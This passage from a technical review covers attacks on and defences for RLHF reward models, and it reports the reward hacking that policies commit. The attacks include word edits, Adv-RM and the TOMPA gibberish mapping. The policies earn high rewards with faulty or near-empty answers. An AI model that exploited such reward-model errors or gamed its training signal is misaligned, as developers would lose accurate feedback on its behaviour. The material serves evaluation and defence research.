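| REFORM, fine-tuned on the new pairs only | – | 51.51% |

With 512 test pairs per dataset, the losses from full retraining amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs did far worse. It left accuracy barely above 50%, and adding a penalty to keep the model's internal states close to the original raised it only to 52.32%. A developer who finds a batch of errors therefore shouldn't fine-tune on those errors alone.

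There is less evidence for robustness. Pathmanathan and Huang used a language model to alter the preferred responses by padding them, capitalising harmful words, misspelling them or repeating harmful phrases. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than the standard ones, though they did slightly worse with capitals. These are fixed edits, as in *reWordBench*, and the paper includes no search attack on the retrained models. Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim universal robustness. One advantage of REFORM over the hinge penalty is that it trains on errors in both directions, including good responses that score too low.

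### Averaging with similar training examples

Retraining is impossible for someone who only has access to a finished model's scores, and expensive for many others. RewardFusion, the second method from Shen and colleagues, changes only how the scores are used. Given a prompt and a response, it looks up training examples whose SimCSE embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the new text. It then averages their rewards with that of the new text, using the similarities as weights:

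$$r_{\text{fusion}} = \frac{r(x, y) + \sum_j s_j r_j}{1 + \sum_j s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity of training example $j$ and $r_j$ its reward.

With one neighbour at a similarity of 0.96, the new text has a weight of $1/1.96$, or 51%. An edit that raises its reward by 1.0 would raise the average by only 0.51. But if no training example is similar enough, the formula returns the original reward and offers no protection. An attacker could cause this by editing the text until its similarity to every neighbour falls below the threshold.

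RewardFusion raised the share of right answers on contrasting instructions from 53.6% to 55.6%. Combining it with ConvexDA raised the share to 57.3%, still far below the human score of 82.8%. Ordinary accuracy again hardly changed, at 75.9% for the combination. Shen and colleagues report no results against word attacks for either method.

### Detecting edits with a sparse autoencoder

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for signs of an attack inside the reward model. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses this state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the state from them. Its training minimises

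$$\lVert H - \hat{H} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_1,$$

where $H$ is the original state, $\hat{H}$ the rebuilt one and $Z$ the feature activations. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most features at zero. The autoencoders in the paper have 16,384 features and read the reward model's twelfth layer.

To detect an attack, the researchers averaged each feature over the tokens of a response and took the difference between the two responses. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish pairs that an attack had flipped from unedited pairs. For paraphrases of Anthropic HH pairs that flipped Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time. The same classifier trained on the raw internal states was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

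This striking difference could come from the classifier recognising GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote all the flipped paraphrases and none of the unedited text. The paper partly tests this by having Claude write new paraphrases for the same attack. Accuracy fell to 72.5%, which suggests that the rewriter's style accounted for some of the original result. The classifier still scored a flipped pair higher than an unedited one 89.6% of the time, so part of the fall probably comes from a classification threshold that doesn't suit the new paraphrases. The harmless examples in a sharper test would include GPT-4o paraphrases that did not flip the reward model.

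Even at 94.6% accuracy, false alarms would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 pairs had been attacked, and the classifier erred equally often on attacked and harmless pairs, it would catch nine or ten of the attacks but also flag about 53 harmless pairs, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. The classifier also needs two responses to compare, so it is more useful for screening preference data than for checking single responses.

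### Correcting the score

The same paper tries two methods of repairing the scores, neither of which changes the reward model's weights. Feature steering finds the 200 features whose activity rises most under attack and suppresses them before the model computes its reward. Residual correction leaves the model's computation unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to the score, based on all the features. The adjustment is trained to restore the right order of attacked pairs, with a penalty for any adjustment to unedited pairs.

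The researchers tested both on pairs that the Skywork model had ranked correctly until an attack flipped the ranking. The table covers paraphrases from Anthropic HH.

| Method | Flipped pairs restored | Unedited pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Steering on raw internal states | 8.0% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Feature steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
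| Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |

Either autoencoder method leaves 70% to 80% of the flips in place. With Claude's paraphrases, each restored only 17.8%. Residual correction did much better on appended warnings and endorsements, restoring 81.3% of the flipped pairs. It still restored 68.7% when the researchers replaced the phrases with new ones. A fixed phrase probably leaves a more recognisable trace than scattered changes of wording.

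Feature steering also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, mostly in the parts of the benchmark that need careful reading. For example, the Skywork model's accuracy at judging whether answers follow precise instructions fell from 61.2% to 40.0%. For the smaller Qwen-based Skywork model, steering restored 44.0% of the flipped paraphrases but reduced RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to 59.6%.

The value of a correction therefore depends on how common attacks are. On the pairs in the table, feature steering breaks 14.2% of the unedited rankings and restores 29.5% of the flipped ones, so it does more good than harm only if attacks have flipped more than about 32% of the pairs. For residual correction, the break-even point is about 23%. An attack was able to flip every one of these pairs, which makes them unusually fragile, so the corrections should do less harm to ordinary pairs. Residual correction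 left the RewardBench 2 score unchanged, which supports this.

A control experiment casts doubt on even the 29.5%. On another reward model, Poisoned-Reward-7B, suppressing 200 randomly chosen features restored 34.8% of the flipped paraphrases, against 35.4% for the 200 selected features. The attack stops as soon as the margin reaches zero, so many flipped pairs are probably near-ties, and almost any disturbance will push some of them back. Steering may therefore not be removing the cause of the paraphrase errors at all. The selected features did matter for the backdoor trigger, where suppressing them restored 95.1%, against 14.1% for random ones.

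### Retesting after the repair

A tester should attack the whole repaired system from scratch, including any detector, correction or average over neighbours, because edits found against the old model may miss the new one's weaknesses. The tests of sparse autoencoders instead used edits found by attacking the unmodified reward model, and applied the correction only afterwards. An attacker who could see the corrected scores would keep editing until those flipped too.

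The new attacks should include kinds of edit that the training didn't. Combined training cut the success rate of inserted sentences to 0.03%, and Tamber and colleagues kept the test sentences separate from the training ones, but the model had still practised on that kind of insertion. The masked-model swaps give a better idea of what happens with an unfamiliar attack. Other candidates are:

- synonym swaps based on word embeddings, which Tamber and colleagues list among the attacks they left out;
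- edits that lower the preferred response's score, because the hinge penalty doesn't cover them;
- paraphrases from several language models, to avoid testing for one writer's style;
- optimised gibberish. The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* has a language model write ordinary text, then replaces its tokens according to a fixed mapping before the reward model scores the result. It worked on reward models built from both Llama and Qwen, and a tester would have to train a new attacker against the repaired model.

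The search budget for attacking a repaired model needs to be at least as large as before the repair, and preferably larger. After combined training, the average successful string attack takes 136 steps instead of 68, so a limit of 100 steps would probably miss many of the remaining flips. A small search can make a repaired model look much safer than it is, as happened with the retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained against string edits.

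The retest should also repeat the ordinary accuracy benchmarks and add something like the contrasting instructions, because a model can become harder to flip by ignoring changes that matter.

Differences of a few points between repaired models may be noise. As Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of PGD training, the success rate of string edits went from 84.3% to 89.0% and then to 85.7%, while that of inserted sentences went from 3.97% to 1.99% and then to 4.01%. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show how much of this variation is due to chance. Developers would also be wise to save one kind of attack for the final test, because an attack no longer counts as unseen once they have adjusted the training in response to its results.

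## What these attacks say about reinforcement learning

Developers harden reward models mainly to get better policies. But a flip shows only that the reward model misjudges a particular text, and that error can mislead a policy only if the policy writes the text during training. In the most direct test so far, hardening a reward model against small edits made the resulting policies slightly better. Other experiments show that a reward model can withstand edits and still mislead a policy badly.

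### Why a policy might find the same errors

Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, as an attack does, so Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats reward learning as a game in which the policy searches for the biggest exploit, so a good reward model resists exploitation by the policy trained on it.

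This search often succeeds. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates a result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then fell.

An error in an answer's score can harm training even if the best answer still scores highest. Many training algorithms sample several answers to each prompt from the policy and compare each answer's score with the average. Training makes an answer more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Training should make the third answer less likely. But if a stray phrase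 adds 0.3 to its score, the score rises to 0.9 and the average to 0.775, so training makes that answer more likely.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) assumes that such sign errors are a frequent cause of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. Its method calculates the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that would reverse the sign of each answer's advantage, then gives an answer less weight in training if that change is small. In most of the paper's tests, the resulting policies won more comparisons than policies from other methods. The method considers changes to the reward model instead of changes to the text, so the results support the link between sign errors and reward hacking more than they support word-level testing.

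### Why it might not

A policy's search covers many prompts but tries few answers to each. In Tamber and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote four answers per prompt, in batches of 128 prompts. Their warm-up settings imply about 640 batches, or some 330,000 answers. For a single response, their beam search could score more than a third of that number of versions.

The penalty for drifting from the starting policy also makes some errors unprofitable. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

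$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The policy that maximises this gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. An edited answer $y'$ therefore becomes more likely than the original $y$ only if $\beta$ is below

$$\beta^* = \frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y' \mid x)},$$

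assuming that the edit raises the score and makes the text less likely. This break-even penalty is the gain in score divided by the loss in log-probability.

Suppose an odd synonym raises the score by 0.3 and makes the answer 3,000 times less likely, a drop of 8 in log-probability. A penalty coefficient of $0.3/8$, or about 0.04, would cancel the gain. Tamber and colleagues used coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, with scores rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1, so this swap would still raise the reward after the penalty. Now suppose an attack makes 45 such swaps and raises the score by 3 in total. A coefficient of only $3/360$, or about 0.008, would cancel that gain, so the edited text would lower the reward at either setting. The penalty is thus a better defence against heavily garbled text than against one or two effective words.

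The formula describes a policy that has finished optimising, but real training stops well before that. A policy also can't learn from text it never writes. With four attempts per prompt, it would rarely try a particular swap that has one chance in 3,000, and two such swaps together would have one chance in nine million. An attack avoids these odds by keeping the first swap while it looks for the second. A policy can build up edits in the same way, but only if the first one raises the reward by itself and appears often enough for training to reinforce it. However, a phrase that a policy learns on one prompt may work on thousands of others, whereas most attacks start afresh on each response.

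### SEAM: weighting errors by their probability

In June 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed a measure called SEAM that combines the size of a reward model's errors with the policy's chance of writing the misjudged text. They had trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality on StackExchange data and run reinforcement learning with each pair. Past a certain point, a better policy or a more accurate reward model no longer improved the result.

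To find out why, they had people and their best reward model compare answers from two of the policies to 1,000 prompts. The people and the reward model disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, although the model had performed consistently on ordinary test data. Agreement didn't improve when they rebuilt the models from larger versions of LLaMa2. It was 60.5% with 7 billion parameters and 60.4% with 70 billion. Some of the disagreement is probably due to noise in the human judgments.

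For a prompt $x$ with a good reference answer $y$, SEAM adds up the errors over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of worse answers:

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{X}} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, \epsilon(y'), \qquad \epsilon(y') = \max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big).$$

A worse answer counts as an error only if the reward model scores it above the reference. Lu and colleagues tried three sources of worse answers, with 30 answers per prompt. In one variant, GPT-4 wrote the answers, and in another, they were good answers to similar but different questions. The adversarial variant used answers from search attacks such as PWWS, and every successful attack added an error.

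Lu and colleagues removed the prompts with the lowest SEAM values because those are the worst prompts, although in the original formula a high value means large and likely errors. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so to adjust for length, the researchers later replaced the probability with its logarithm divided by the length of the text. That number is negative, so larger errors push SEAM further below zero.

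Taken literally, the adjustment also reverses the weighting by probability. Suppose the reward model overrates two texts by 1.0 each. The first has an adjusted log-probability of −1.81, the average for one of the other variants, and the second has −9.87, the average for PWWS. They contribute −1.81 and −9.87 to SEAM, so the second text counts more than five times as much, even though the policy would hardly ever write it. Raising $e$ to the power of the adjusted log-probability would fix this. The weights would then be 0.16 and 0.00005, and the highest values of SEAM would again mark the worst prompts. The slip probably matters less when SEAM ranks prompts within a single variant, because the texts there have more similar probabilities.

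Removing the lowest 20% of prompts improved the trained policies by 4.5%, as rated by GPT-4, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Filtering with worse answers written by GPT-4 was the most useful, followed by filtering with answers to similar questions and then with word-level attacks. Lu and colleagues attribute the attacks' low ranking to the low probability of the attacked texts under the policy. This is modest evidence that the errors found by word-level attacks don't reliably indicate which errors matter in training.

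SEAM can also miss problems because it uses the policy's probabilities from the start of training, and training changes them. A phrase that is unlikely at first can become common if it earns a high score.

### Policies trained on hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested the link directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with three reward models: an ordinary one and two that had gone through combined adversarial training, at medium and high strength. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. It rated each comparison from −2 to 2, where 1 means "slightly better".

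| Hardened reward model | Penalty $\beta$ | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

Each row compares a policy trained on a hardened reward model with one trained on the ordinary reward model. All four differences are statistically significant but small. If a tie counts as half a win, the policies trained on hardened reward models won 52% to 53% of comparisons. An average rating of 0.10 is a tenth of the way from "equal" to "slightly better".

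The effect looks larger when compared with the overall gain from reinforcement learning. At the stronger penalty of 0.02, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the original Llama model by 0.21, while both policies trained on hardened reward models beat the Llama model by 0.32. At the weaker penalty, the figures were 0.29 and 0.34.

The policies trained on hardened reward models also tended to drift less from the starting model, and least with high-strength training. Tamber and colleagues take less drift and better answers together as a sign of reduced reward hacking. That is plausible, but their figures suggest there wasn't much hacking to reduce. If the policy had been badly exploiting the ordinary reward model, a weaker penalty should have made its answers worse. Instead, its lead over the original model rose from 0.21 to 0.29. The advantage of hardening should also have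 grown as the policy became freer to exploit errors, but it was slightly smaller at the weaker penalty.

The better answers could also come from better accuracy, since the medium-strength reward model did slightly better than the ordinary one on benchmarks. But the high-strength model had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary model and a slightly worse loss on held-out comparisons, and its policies did just as well as the medium-strength model's. Robustness therefore probably accounts for some of the gain.

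Even then, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word-level robustness. The adversarial training also covered character edits, inserted sentences and shifts in the embeddings, and any of these could have caused the difference in results. The significance tests cover only variation between prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

### Adv-RM: a policy trained to fool the reward model

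Other attacks let a language model write the whole response. Bukharin and colleagues published one such attack, Adv-RM, in April 2025. They trained a policy to write responses that score well on the target reward model and badly on a second one. If a response scored above the starting model's average on the target, the policy received the target's score minus about ten times the second model's score. Otherwise it received a much lower reward.

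The table shows how often the attack produced a pair that the target and human judges ranked in opposite orders. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method, and the standard errors are mostly five to six percentage points.

| Target reward model | TextFooler | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
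| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation. TextFooler could not have found the Skywork model's weakness, because swapping synonyms cannot turn an answer into a copy of the prompt.

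The middle column is the most relevant to what policies do by themselves. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and it still fooled the reward models far less often than Adv-RM did. In a separate test with simulated preferences, such a policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, like too much formatting. An attack designed to find errors can therefore make a reward model look much more dangerous than it is in an ordinary training run of that length.

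The measured success rate also depended heavily on the judge. On the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Adv-RM's success rate was 83.0% with human judges, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool the judges too.

They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as dispreferred examples, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process once. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. With simulated preferences, where the true score was known, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and the main benefit was that quality didn't decline later in training. The method therefore helps most when a developer can't tell when to stop training the policy. It took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for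 ordinary training.

### TOMPA: removing the limits on the text

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026) describes an attack called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which uses a fixed mapping to turn a language model's answers into gibberish. The mapping has two versions. One decodes the token numbers that Qwen3-8B produces with the vocabulary of the Llama-based Skywork reward model, in which the same numbers stand for different tokens. The other randomly shuffles the Llama vocabulary.

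Both versions outscored GPT-5's answers almost every time on that reward model, and in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases on a similar one built on Qwen. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the shuffled version repeated strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule". The Llama reward model gave this output 43.75 points and GPT-5's story 30.63.

Training the language model made the attack effective. Before training, the shuffled text scored −18.15 on average and beat GPT-5 in only nine of 800 cases (1.125%). A policy doesn't need to start from a successful attack, because training only requires some bad answers to score higher than others. Errors that look out of reach at the start are therefore still a reason to worry.

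TOMPA differs from ordinary training in two ways that make the reward model's errors easier to reach. First, its mapping turns the language model's output into gibberish before the reward model scores it, so the policy can start from fluent text. Without the mapping, the policy would have to write the gibberish itself, which is extremely unlikely at first. Second, the attack removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. TOMPA is therefore strong evidence that the reward model would badly misjudge such text, but it gives little reason to expect a normal policy to produce it.

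TOMPA also found an error that depends on length, which word swaps in a 200-word answer would not have revealed. When the researchers cut the Qwen-written responses short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length tested up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

### What word edits miss and what they measure well

The clearest warning against relying on edits comes from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and tested them with fixed edits, optimised tokens and reinforcement learning. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. The team then added up to 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems:

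| Process reward model | Score without added tokens | Score with optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 |

The Qwen model passed both tests, since rewording hardly affected its scores and the optimised tokens lowered them, but reinforcement learning still exploited it. Policies in the study earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The policy trained with Skywork's model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, while the one trained with Qwen's avoided mistakes by writing very little. Low accuracy is unsurprising for a small model on hard problems, but the rewards should have been low too.

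One of the fixed edits did reveal a weakness that training could exploit. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced the question and left the solution unchanged, the Qwen model still gave high scores. If a reward model's score barely depends on whether the solution fits the question, empty answers can easily earn high scores. Tests that change the meaning and check that the score falls may therefore be more informative about training than tests that preserve the meaning.

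Benchmark accuracy isn't a reliable guide to policy quality either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

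One big advantage of word edits over a training run is that they isolate the cause of a failure. If a policy turns out badly, the fault may lie in the reward model, the penalty, the prompts, the learning rate or the judge. But if replacing three words in a bad answer makes the reward model score it above a good one, and people still prefer the good one, the reward model is wrong and the tester knows which words exposed the error. The tester can also run the same test on another reward model, without the randomness of training a policy.

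Word-level attacks have only a modest compute advantage over training a policy. Tamber and colleagues' HotFlip test took about a day on one H100 processor, while training a policy of the same size as the reward model took about 20 hours on four L40S processors, which are less powerful.

A tester can make word-level results more relevant to training by calculating the break-even penalty for every flipped text, which takes only the scores and two log-probabilities from the starting policy. Flips whose break-even penalty is higher than the penalty the developer plans to use deserve the most attention. The tester can then do a short training run with a weaker penalty than planned and have people compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

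Answers that people reject can then go back into the reward model's training data, this time as text that a policy wrote. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of this retraining, with a stronger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some remained.
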